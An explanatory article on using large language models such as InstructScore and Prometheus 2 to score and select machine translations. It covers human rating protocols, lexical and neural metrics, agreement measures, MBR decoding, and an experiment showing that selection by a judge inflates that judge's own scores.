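# Large language models as judges of machine translation: what happens when they score or select translations

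## How translations are scored and how a score can select them

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Having people read all the output would be too slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on automatic scores to measure its quality. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score translations. They show the model a text and its translation and ask for a rating. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. A system can also use the ratings to select translations, for example by generating twenty translations of a sentence and keeping the one the judge rates highest. Translations chosen this way score higher with the judge that chose them and often lower on older metrics, and it is unclear whether a reader would find them better or worse.

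The source is the original text, and a candidate is any translation under evaluation. A reference is a translation that serves as the model answer, traditionally written by a professional translator. Even a good reference is only one of many acceptable translations. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which each year has many systems translate the same texts and runs a parallel competition for scoring methods. Its references are no longer always human translations. For the 2026 scoring task, WMT (2026) announced references made of machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected.

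### Ratings by people

Two protocols dominate human evaluation, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of LLM-based translation evaluators, describes both as de facto gold standards. Under the older one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks every stretch of text that contains an error, gives it a category such as mistranslation or awkward style, and grades it minor or major. The score follows from the counts:

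MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

A flawless translation gets 0, and one with a major and two minor errors gets −7. Some papers drop the minus sign and report error points, so lower is better. WMT adopted MQM for testing metrics in 2021. In the same year, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*) had professional translators annotate output from the best systems of the previous WMT with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked the translations substantially differently from WMT's crowd workers and placed human translations clearly above machine output.

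MQM requires expensive experts, and its formula adds up errors without regard to length, so a long paragraph scores worse than a short sentence of the same quality. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter protocol, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators still mark minor and major errors, but they skip the categories and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In one published example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb that means "put in", and the annotator gave it 70. Another translation turned collards and chard into cabbages and lard, and got 17. Across 12 systems and one human translation, ESA matched WMT's own MQM ranking on 94.9% of system pairs, the same rate as a fresh MQM campaign.

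For 2026, WMT switched to contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees three candidates side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested this method on English–Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). Showing candidates side by side instead of one at a time cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

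For *Hy-MT3*, a report on a family of translation models, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations out of 100. The scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Annotators also differ in strictness. In the data of Kocmi and colleagues, one group of MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's own group marked 3.37. Human ratings are the best measure available, and averaging them over hundreds of segments makes them more reliable, but a single rating is weak evidence of a translation's quality.

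### Lexical and neural metrics

The oldest automatic scores still in use are lexical metrics, which count what a candidate shares with the reference. BLEU counts matching word sequences up to four words long and penalises candidates that are too short. chrF uses character sequences, normally of one to six characters. It computes precision P, the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the candidate. It averages each over the six lengths and combines them with extra weight on recall:

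chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

A lexical metric cannot detect a paraphrase. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) gives a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", roughly "as anyone could have foretold". One human translator wrote that the outbreak happened "on cue", another that it occurred "predictably". If "The outbreak happened on cue" is the reference and punctuation is ignored, the correct translation "The outbreak occurred predictably" gets a chrF of about 44. "The outbreak never happened", which contradicts the source, gets about 66 because it repeats the eight letters of "happened".

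Neural metrics address this weakness. They are networks trained on past human ratings to predict the rating of a new translation. COMET-22, trained largely on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, turns the source, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, and computes a score from all three. BLEURT uses only the candidate and the reference. xCOMET also detects individual errors. The latest MetricX is built on an LLM, Google's Gemma 3, but it counts as a neural metric because further training has made it output only a number.

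Some neural metrics score a translation against its source text alone, without a reference translation. This is called quality estimation. CometKiwi is the standard example, and xCOMET and MetricX each have a version that does it too. Quality estimation matters for selection because a system translating a new text has no reference to compare against. All these widely used scores, lexical and neural, are established metrics, as distinct from LLM judges.

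Higher scores are better on some scales and worse on others, so results are easy to misread. The values below come from *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) and describe the ordinary output of Tower-v2-7B, an LLM built for translation. The last two rows are for Chinese to English, and the others are for English to Chinese.

| Score | Kind | Better translations score | Tower-v2-7B |
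|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | lexical | higher | 44.46 |
| chrF | lexical | higher | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | neural | higher | 87.22 |
| BLEURT | neural | higher | 72.89 |
| xCOMET | neural | higher | 87.27 |
| CometKiwi | quality estimation | higher | 81.23 |
| MetricX | neural | lower | 1.40 |
| Prometheus 2 | LLM judge | higher | 3.54 |
| InstructScore | LLM judge | closer to zero | −6.07 |

MetricX is an error score, so a fall from 1.40 to 1.30 is an improvement. InstructScore values are negative, and those closer to zero are better, so a rise from −6 to −5 is also an improvement.

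### LLM judges

An LLM can judge translations without special training, although some judges, such as InstructScore, are trained for the task. In 2023 Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced GEMBA, a set of simple prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), its scores agreed with human MQM rankings of whole systems as well as any metric of the time. GEMBA uses direct rating, in which the model receives the source, one candidate and sometimes a reference, and returns a score. In the other mode, pairwise comparison, the model receives two candidates and picks the better one. The University of Amsterdam's team used this mode in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), with a prompt that labels the translations A and B, supplies a rubric and tells the model to ignore the labels.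 Pairwise comparison yields no absolute score, and comparing every pair among twenty candidates takes 190 calls to the model, whereas direct rating takes twenty. Either mode can be expensive and hard to reproduce, as *PEAR* (2026) notes in introducing its own pairwise metric.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test a metric or a judge by measuring how well it agrees with human ratings, at two levels. At the system level, they average each system's scores over a whole test set and compare the averages. At the instance level, which WMT papers call the segment level, they compare the scores of single translations. A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the instance level, because averaging over hundreds of translations largely cancels out random mistakes, though not mistakes that all go in the same direction.

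Both tests need a measure of how far two rankings agree. The classic one is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose people rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and a metric ranks them W, Y, X, Z. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of systems and disagree only on the order of X and Y, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

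Tau ignores the size of the gap between two systems, so swapping two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as swapping a good one and a terrible one. At the system level, WMT has moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how statistically certain each difference is. At the instance level, its 2026 evaluation used a measure that DiIanni and Deutsch proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. This measure is the correlation between human and automatic score differences, taken only between translations of the same source.

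LLM judges have improved quickly on these tests, but in 2025 they led only at the system level. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a system-level agreement of 0.849 for GPT-4.1, 0.789 for chrF and 0.709 for COMET-22. For single translations, GPT-4.1 came last at 0.489, behind chrF at 0.554 and COMET-22 at 0.539. The test texts that year were long and deliberately difficult, and the strength of lexical metrics such as chrF surprised the organisers.

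A year later, the best LLM judges led at both levels. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924 for systems and 0.736 for single translations, compared with 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF and 0.862 and 0.610 for COMET-22. The single-translation figures are not comparable with those from 2025 because the measure had changed. A judge's performance depends heavily on its underlying model. One built on the older Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below chrF's 0.746.

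If a current top judge and chrF disagree about ordinary translations, the judge is more likely to be right, even though chrF is more established. The competition results are much weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy on translations it has picked itself, because the competition tested the judges on a broad mix of systems and not on their own selections.

### From a score to a choice

A translation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. It produces a single translation and is the usual baseline in selection experiments. Beam search, long the standard method in machine translation, keeps several partial translations at once and so gets closer to the most probable complete sentence.

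Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs give different translations. A set of these translations of one source text is called a candidate pool. Pombal and colleagues, for example, drew pools of 20 by epsilon sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a threshold, in this case 0.02.

The simplest way to choose from a pool is best-of-n selection, which scores each of the n candidates separately and keeps the one with the highest score. It can use any score that doesn't require a reference, whether from quality estimation or an LLM judge.

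Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes it possible to use a reference-based metric when no reference exists. The other candidates stand in for the reference, and the winner is the candidate with the best average score against them:

$$h_{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{r \in H} u(h, r)$$

H is the candidate pool, and the utility u(h, r) is the metric's score for candidate h when r is used as the reference. The name comes from decision theory, where risk is expected loss, so minimising risk means maximising expected utility.

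Take a pool of three candidates, A, B and C, and a metric that gives the same score whichever of two texts plays the reference. It scores A against B at 0.8, A against C at 0.6, and B against C at 0.7. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself:

| Candidate | Scores against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 |

MBR decoding keeps B because it is closest, on average, to the model's other translations. (The formula also compares each candidate with itself, but this doesn't change the order if every self-comparison scores 1.) That closeness is a sign of quality only if the model's translations resemble those of competent translators, and nothing in this example checks B against the source. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a pool of n candidates needs about n² scores, or 400 for a pool of 20 and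 a million for a pool of 1,000.

One reason to use MBR decoding is that the most probable translation can be a bad one. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) explains that a model spreads its probability over a huge number of sentences, and the single most probable output can be anomalous. Earlier work had found that it is often the empty string. Such an output scores poorly under MBR because it is unlike the other probable outputs. Müller and Sennrich tested this by adding untranslated copies of the source to a model's training data. When copies made up around 10% of the examples, about half of the translations from beam search were copies, compared with below 10% from MBR decoding. They also found that MBR reproduces the biases of its metric. Translations selected by BLEU were shorter than the references,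 and those selected by the usual form of chrF were longer.

Müller and Sennrich had used only lexical metrics. Freitag and colleagues were the first to run MBR with neural ones. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from an English–German model, selected translations with each of several metrics, and had professional translators annotate the results with MQM. Beam search averaged 2.03 error points per segment, compared with 1.57 and 1.66 for selection with two versions of BLEURT and 0.39 for a human translation. German-to-English translation improved only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.27 with the newer version of BLEURT.

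The better translations were also much less probable, so the most probable translation is often not the best one. With the newer BLEURT, the average log-probability fell from −11.5 to −24.4. For the outbreak sentence, for example, the model gave a log-probability of −2.8 to its own clumsy version, in which the outbreak came "with announcement", and about −18 to each of the two human translations.

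In the same English–German experiment, the lexical metrics fell after selection, BLEU from 34.3 to 25.4 and chrF from 62.5 to 57.7, but the professionals found fewer errors. A drop in chrF after selection by a neural metric is therefore weak evidence that the translations got worse.

Selection can also make translations worse, as it did in two cases in the same study. When a smaller model supplied the candidates, MBR with BLEURT lowered the translators' ratings from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, although the BLEURT score rose slightly. When Freitag and colleagues used two quality-estimation metrics from 2020 and 2021 for best-of-n selection from the larger model's 1,000 samples, the ratings were 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. A bad candidate can win best-of-n selection with a single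 mistaken high score, but to win under MBR it has to score well against most of the pool. The metrics are old and the pools were unfiltered, so the size of the loss may be different with current systems.

By 2025, selecting translations by metric was common enough to worry the organisers of WMT. Their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used only automatic metrics. They warned that it might be biased towards systems that use MBR decoding or choose translations by quality estimation, since selecting by a score tends to inflate that score. They left the official ranking to human evaluation.

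## How Prometheus and InstructScore judge a translation

InstructScore and Prometheus 2 are language models that anyone can download and run. InstructScore and the smaller version of Prometheus 2 each have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards. Both models learned to judge mainly from text that GPT-4 wrote. InstructScore compares a translation with a reference, lists the errors and takes off points for each one. Prometheus 2 can grade any kind of text. It reads a rubric, writes a paragraph of feedback and gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

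### InstructScore: points off for each error

In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to build a metric that explains its scores and needs no human ratings for training. They started from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model trained mostly on English, and used GPT-4 to produce the training examples. GPT-4 proposed 100 subject areas with 100 topics in each, then wrote a sentence on each topic, for a total of 10,000. For each sentence, the researchers randomly chose a number of errors from one to five, and a severity and a type from the MQM list for each error. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of the sentence, a version with the chosen errors, and an explanation of each error.

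GPT-4 did not always produce the type of error requested. In one published example, it had to insert a major grammar error into a correct sentence that warns against overwhelming readers with information. It wrote "making the reader bored with too many details", which is grammatical but means something else, and the example kept its grammar error label.

LLaMA learned to write the error list from two texts, with the paraphrase as the reference and the faulty version as the candidate. If the original sentence had been the reference, it would have shared more wording with the faulty version, and the model might have learned to rely on that overlap. InstructScore doesn't take the source text as input, so it cannot detect a mistake in the reference.

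A second round of training used real machine translations. Xu and colleagues took 2,000 Chinese-to-English translations from WMT systems and had the model write eight error reports on each. GPT-4 checked the reports for faults, such as quoting a phrase that appears only in the reference, and the researchers then trained the model on 4,777 of the best reports.

One of the published reports concerns a sentence about awards at Zhejiang University. The reference mentions "diagnosing disease through breath, and accurately seeking for source of smog". The machine translation has "judge diseases, accurately search for the source of fog", and later calls the university's annual academic conference an "academic annual meeting". After both rounds of training, InstructScore listed three errors:

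| Location | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "judge diseases" | missing content | major | −5 |
| "accurately search for the source of fog" | style | major | −5 |
| "academic annual meeting" | inaccurate translation | minor | −1 |

The points add up to −11. InstructScore uses MQM's weights but lists at most five errors, so its lowest possible score is −25. Tower-v2-7B's average of −6.07 corresponds to roughly one major and one minor error per translation.

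The report on the Zhejiang sentence is only partly right. Its explanation is correct that fog is not smog, but it classifies this mistranslation as a style error. It also omits that "through breath" is missing from the translation. Before the second round of training, the model had listed the same three errors with the same severities, but its explanation for the last one was that the translation added the word "annual", which is also in the reference. The second round corrected that explanation and left the score at −11.

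Across the test data, the second round also improved the explanations but not the scores' agreement with human ratings. Three annotators checked reports on 100 translations, and the share of correct entries rose from 77% to 88%, while Kendall's tau between InstructScore and human ratings went from 0.404 to 0.403. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score beside it is accurate.

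An absurd explanation can also come with a plausible score. In one translation, a businessman "feels ironic about Intel's entry into wafer foundry", when in the reference he thinks it is ironic. An early version of InstructScore marked the opening "So" as a major error and the omission of "into" as a minor one, although the translation contains "into". It missed "feels ironic", the only obvious mistake. Its total of −6 is about what a strict annotator might have given for that mistake and a small blemish.

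InstructScore's ratings nevertheless agreed with human ratings nearly as well as those of the best metrics of its time. On individual Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2022 competition, its tau was 0.403, compared with 0.428 for COMET-22, 0.382 for the original GEMBA prompt with GPT-4, 0.361 for BLEURT and 0.154 for chrF. Unlike COMET-22 and BLEURT, InstructScore was not trained on human ratings.

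InstructScore did worse in languages other than English. The researchers trained a separate version for translations into German, which performed worse than COMET-22, BLEURT and a prompted GPT-3.5. They suspected that LLaMA's training data contained too little German. In one German report, the model took off a point for "hervorragende" where the reference had "exzellente". Both words mean "excellent", and the model wrote in its explanation that the choice was not incorrect.

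### Prometheus 2: a rubric and a grade

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted an open replacement for GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers. Their model takes four inputs and returns two outputs:

$$(i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \qquad s \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 5\}$$

Here i is the instruction, r is the response to be graded, a is an optional reference answer that would deserve a 5, and e is the rubric. The rubric names a criterion and describes what each grade means. The model first writes the feedback v and then the score s. Earlier studies found that judges agree better with people when they write feedback first and when they have a reference answer.

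To grade the machine translation of the Zhejiang sentence, a user would enter a request to translate the Chinese text as the instruction, the machine translation as the response, and the human translation as the reference answer. A rubric for accuracy might give 2 to a translation with several errors that change the meaning and 4 to one with only slight inaccuracies. Prometheus 2 would then write a paragraph of feedback, perhaps noting the fog and the missing breath test, and end with a grade such as 2. With a rubric for fluency, the same translation might get a 3. Both grades are illustrations, not published results.

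No formula connects Prometheus's feedback to its grade, whereas anyone can recompute InstructScore's −11 from its list of errors. Prometheus also has only five whole-number grades to choose from. If it gives each of twenty candidates one grade, at least four must share a grade, and several may tie for the best.

The training data cover 1,000 rubrics and 20,000 instructions, all in English. GPT-4 wrote five answers to each instruction, one for every grade, along with the feedback. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, to grade these answers. They trained a second copy to choose the better of two answers, using 200,000 pairs drawn from the same material. Then they merged the two copies by averaging their parameters:

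$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{grade}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{choose}}$$

The final model uses a variant of this formula that discards a random part of what each copy learned and scales up the rest. Merging worked better than training a single model on both tasks. On three sets of chatbot answers, the merged model's grades had an average correlation of 0.624 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.485 for the jointly trained model. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. A larger Prometheus 2, built the same way on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, did slightly better.

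Agreement with people was lower. On 2,000 chatbot answers, the 7B model's grades correlated with human ratings at 0.545, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4. Without the reference answer, the figures fell to 0.425 and 0.616. The 7B model was also less consistent than GPT-4 when it graded the same answers three times with random sampling. None of these tests involved translation; the "MT" in MT Bench, one of the benchmarks, stands for "multi-turn".

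### What translation examples add

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested Prometheus 2 on translation in *M-Prometheus*, and it performed little better than chance. They used machine translations of book passages, from English into German and Chinese and from German into English and Chinese. Students had rated these translations. Each judge graded them without a reference translation, and the researchers compared its ranking with the students'.

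| Judge | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no training as a judge | 0.177 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.394 |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 0.408 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 0.435 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 0.479 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.125 means that the judge ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. M-Prometheus 7B ordered about 72% correctly. Book passages are difficult for most metrics because they require a lot of context, and Prometheus 2 depends on references more than GPT-4 does, so Prometheus 2 may do better on news sentences with a reference. But a high grade from its 7B model alone is poor evidence that a translation is good.

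M-Prometheus keeps the Prometheus format but builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and adds training examples in other languages. For translation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2,000 source texts for each of eight language pairs, with a reference and five translations of each text, one for every grade. Half of the resulting 80,000 examples omit the reference, so the model also learns to judge without one. No person graded the translations. A translation has a grade of 2 because Claude was asked to write one that deserved a 2, so the judge may have inherited Claude's biases about what good translation looks like.

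Pombal and colleagues trained several 7B judges, varying one thing at a time, to find out which change mattered. With only the English data of Prometheus 2, a judge built on Mistral reached a tau of 0.075 on the book passages, and one built on Qwen2.5 reached 0.284. Adding Claude's translation examples raised the Qwen judge's tau from 0.284 to 0.422. Using general grading examples that Claude had written in five other languages instead raised it only to 0.337, and using a machine-translated version of the English data lowered it to 0.222. The better underlying model and the translation examples made the largest differences. M-Prometheus is therefore a much more credible judge of translations than Prometheus.

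### Judges that are only prompted

The GEMBA judges have no special training, so their users can switch to a stronger model when one appears. GEMBA-MQM, a successor to the prompts that Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, uses short instructions and a few annotated examples to prompt a model to list errors in the style of MQM. GEMBA-ESA, which WMT used in its 2025 translation competition, follows the ESA protocol and works without a reference.

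*Beyond Prompts* compared Prometheus and InstructScore with professional linguists. Its team, mostly from the Russian company Yandex, took 300 English texts with two Russian translations each. Three linguists independently marked the errors in all 600 translations. Two linguists' marks served as the reference, and the third's were used to show how well one expert's marks match another's.

The comparison uses three figures for finding errors. Recall R is the share of errors in the key that an evaluator finds, and precision P is the share of its own marks that match an error in the key. F1 combines them:

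$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A fourth figure, more relevant to selection, is how often the evaluator's MQM scores rank the two translations of a text in the same order as the key does. All values are percentages. The prompted judges in this table use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 unless noted otherwise.

| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
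| xCOMET-XXL (neural metric) | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 24.9 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| ORBIT, one model | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| ORBIT, three models | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

ORBIT, the team's own judge, has two versions. The single-model version uses brief instructions and two annotated examples, chosen to cover most types and severities of error. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write an error report, and Claude merges the three. The merged reports contained more of the errors in the key than the third linguist found, at about the same precision.

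The experts' own figures are low because professional linguists often disagree about what counts as an error. Xu and colleagues reported a precision of 89% for InstructScore, but their annotators checked a finished list of errors, and it is much easier to agree with such a list than to produce the same one independently. The two results are therefore weak evidence of which judge is better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, with ORBIT's prompt, was better at choosing between translations than the three merged models. It put 74.7% of pairs in the right order, almost as many as the third linguist. The team estimated that judging 10,000 translations would cost 385 dollars with Gemini alone, 1,720 dollars with the three-model version and 48,920 dollars with one professional linguist.

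The three-model version detected errors at an expert level in only some language pairs. On English-to-German translations with MQM annotations, it reached an F1 of 39.7, compared with 35.7 for a second human annotator. On English-to-Italian translations with ESA annotations, it reached 18.2, compared with 22.6 for the second annotator. ESA annotators mark far fewer errors, so many of the model's extra marks count as false alarms, though some may be real errors that the annotators did not mark.

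### How much depends on the prompt

ORBIT's advantage over GEMBA comes from the prompt, since both ran on the same model. The Yandex team tested several prompts with the older GPT-5.2. A brief version of the annotation rules gave an F1 of 34.2. Adding full definitions of every error category lowered it to 31.2, and adding short examples to those definitions raised it to 39.3.

The quality of longer annotated examples mattered too. Adding examples from WMT's own human annotations lowered the average from 39.3 to 37.0. Two examples chosen for their coverage and annotated jointly by several linguists raised it to 44.8. With these two examples, the brief rules scored 45.7, slightly better than the long ones.

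A prompt that improves one judge's scoring may worsen another's. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine kinds of prompt on four open models as judges in 27 languages. The models scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to math problems from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were human-written references, so differences in the scores came mainly from the judges and prompts rather than the quality of the texts.

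One of the nine prompts was a "Prometheus-style" prompt, which asks for a separate assessment of each criterion before the overall score. Its scores varied more from language to language than those of any other prompt. The researchers gave it to general-purpose models and did not test the trained judge, Prometheus 2, so this result is not direct evidence about how that judge behaves.

Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the text under evaluation produced the clearest reversal between judges. Compared with plain English instructions, it raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points, more than half the distance between the lowest and highest grades. These averages combine the four tasks. For human reference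 translations alone, the particular combination of judge and prompt explained 11.4% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge by itself explained 4.8%.

Changing the prompt changed how closely the judges agreed with people, which matters more for selection than a change in average scores that leaves the ranking of the translations the same. Mehrabi and colleagues also had the judges score about 12,500 human-rated machine translations involving African languages. When the instructions were in the language of the translation, Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.455 with the human ratings, its best result with any prompt, while Aya's had a correlation of 0.219, its worst. When the prompt instead assigned the judge an expert role, the two were nearly equal, at 0.423 for Gemma and 0.404 for Aya.

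Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's decline. But translation errors cannot easily explain the whole reversal, because Gemma improved with the same instructions.

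## What happened when the two judges selected translations

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 and InstructScore to select translations, then scored the results with both judges and with two established metrics, chrF and COMET. Each judge's selections scored much higher than ordinary output when that same judge scored them, but lower than ordinary output on chrF and COMET.

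### The experiment

The texts came from the WMT 2023 Chinese-to-English test set. Tower-v2-7B produced the greedy baseline and the pools of 20 candidates. The researchers then ran MBR decoding on the candidates with COMET-22, with the 7B version of Prometheus 2 and with InstructScore.

MBR decoding suits these judges because it uses the other candidates as references. InstructScore needs a reference, and Prometheus is more accurate with one. Ties between Prometheus's scores are also rarer than in best-of-n selection, because MBR decoding averages 20 whole-number grades for each candidate, so two scores can differ by as little as 0.05.

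The table gives the average scores, with the change from greedy decoding in brackets. Higher is better in every column.

| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 (−0.93) | 82.32 (+0.74) | 3.58 (+0.04) | −5.83 (+0.24) |
| Prometheus | 46.99 (−2.81) | 80.78 (−0.80) | 4.06 (+0.52) | −5.99 (+0.08) |
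| InstructScore | 47.24 (−2.56) | 81.00 (−0.58) | 3.66 (+0.12) | −4.86 (+1.21) |

COMET and both judges each gave their highest scores to the translations they had selected. Prometheus's gain of 0.52 is equivalent to about half the translations moving up a whole grade. InstructScore's gain of 1.21 amounts to a fifth fewer error points, or roughly one fewer major error in every four translations.

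Each judge's scores improved much less when the other judge selected the translations. InstructScore counted an average of only 0.08 fewer error points in Prometheus's selections than in the greedy translations, or one fewer minor error in every twelve or thirteen translations. Prometheus graded InstructScore's selections an average of 0.12 higher than the greedy translations, less than a quarter of the increase for its own selections.

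The two judges do not clearly share a standard that COMET lacks. Prometheus gave a slightly larger gain to InstructScore's selections than to COMET's, as expected if they shared one, but InstructScore gave COMET's selections three times the gain it gave Prometheus's (0.24 compared with 0.08).

Whether selection improved the translations therefore depends on the score used. All three kinds of selection scored higher than greedy decoding with either judge, but lower with chrF. With COMET, only COMET's own selections scored higher than greedy decoding.

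The COMET drops of 0.80 and 0.58 points are not trivial. In the same study, Tower-v2-70B scored only 0.10 COMET points and 0.43 chrF points higher than Tower-v2-7B, a model a tenth of its size, when both used greedy decoding. That comparison is for English to Chinese and the drops are for the other direction, so it is only a rough guide to their size.

### Comparison with neural metrics

Pombal and colleagues conclude that the judges behave like neural metrics, because they raise their own scores and lower the translation metrics. Their fuller results for Chinese to English support only part of this comparison. When COMET or BLEURT selected from the 20 candidates, every neural score improved and only the lexical metrics fell:

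| Scored with | Greedy | COMET selects | BLEURT selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 49.80 | 48.87 | 48.89 |
| BLEU | 23.84 | 22.71 | 22.21 |
| COMET | 81.58 | 82.32 | 81.71 |
| BLEURT | 69.15 | 69.30 | 70.12 |
| CometKiwi | 80.79 | 81.15 | 81.07 |
| xCOMET, with reference | 87.51 | 87.82 | 87.97 |
| xCOMET, without reference | 90.18 | 90.71 | 90.59 |
| MetricX, with reference (lower is better) | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
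| MetricX, without reference (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.85 |

When the two judges selected translations, COMET scores fell, whereas they rose when COMET or BLEURT was used to select. Scores on chrF, which measures overlap with the reference wording, fell in both cases, but about three times as far with the judges. COMET was the only neural metric in the judge experiment.

Selection by a neural metric, like selection by an LLM judge, can lower the score on another neural metric. For English to Chinese, selection by COMET lowered BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55, and selection by BLEURT lowered COMET from 87.22 to 87.06. The other five neural scores improved in both cases. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports similarly mixed results in averages over many languages. Selection by MetricX lowered COMET from 85.2 to 84.9 and BLEURT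 from 77.3 to 76.6, but raised the smaller version of xCOMET from 77.8 to 79.6.

A reader who saw only the COMET and chrF scores from that experiment would have concluded that MetricX made the translations worse by every other measure. Pombal and colleagues report only those two established metrics for the judges' selections, so their results don't show whether BLEURT, xCOMET and MetricX scores fell along with COMET or rose.

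### Limits of the experiment

The baseline differs from the selected translations in two respects, since greedy decoding involves neither sampling nor selection. The reported change is the sum of two effects:

selected − greedy = (selected − random) + (random − greedy)

"Random" means the average score of a candidate drawn blindly from the pool, which Pombal and colleagues do not report. If random candidates score below the greedy baseline, a judge's picks can be better than chance and still score below that baseline.

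There is some sign of this in their data. For Chinese to English, even MBR decoding with BLEU produced a BLEU score of 23.61, slightly below the 23.84 of greedy decoding. Part of the shortfall may instead arise because the method computes BLEU against other candidates, while the final score uses the real reference. For English to Chinese, increasing the pool from 20 candidates to 50 raised the score from 44.34 to 45.49, above the greedy score of 44.46.

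A mathematics test shows how comparing a judge with random selection can change the interpretation of its results. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), judges chose among Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 7B Prometheus picked correct answers 84.32% of the time, compared with 85.67% for greedy decoding and 82.08% for random picks. Selection by Prometheus therefore looks harmful if the baseline is greedy decoding, but useful if it is random selection. In the translation experiment, some of the 0.80-point fall in COMET may likewise come from sampling rather than selection. The pools did contain translations with high COMET scores, since selecting by COMET gave an average of 82.32.

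The study also includes no human ratings of the translations that the judges selected, and automatic scores cannot replace them because the two can disagree. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi to select the best of up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 translations from each setting. Selected translations from the 7B model averaged 67.42 out of 100, compared with 60.22 for unselected ones from the 14B model. But on BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, smaller models never overtook larger ones on average, however many candidates they produced.

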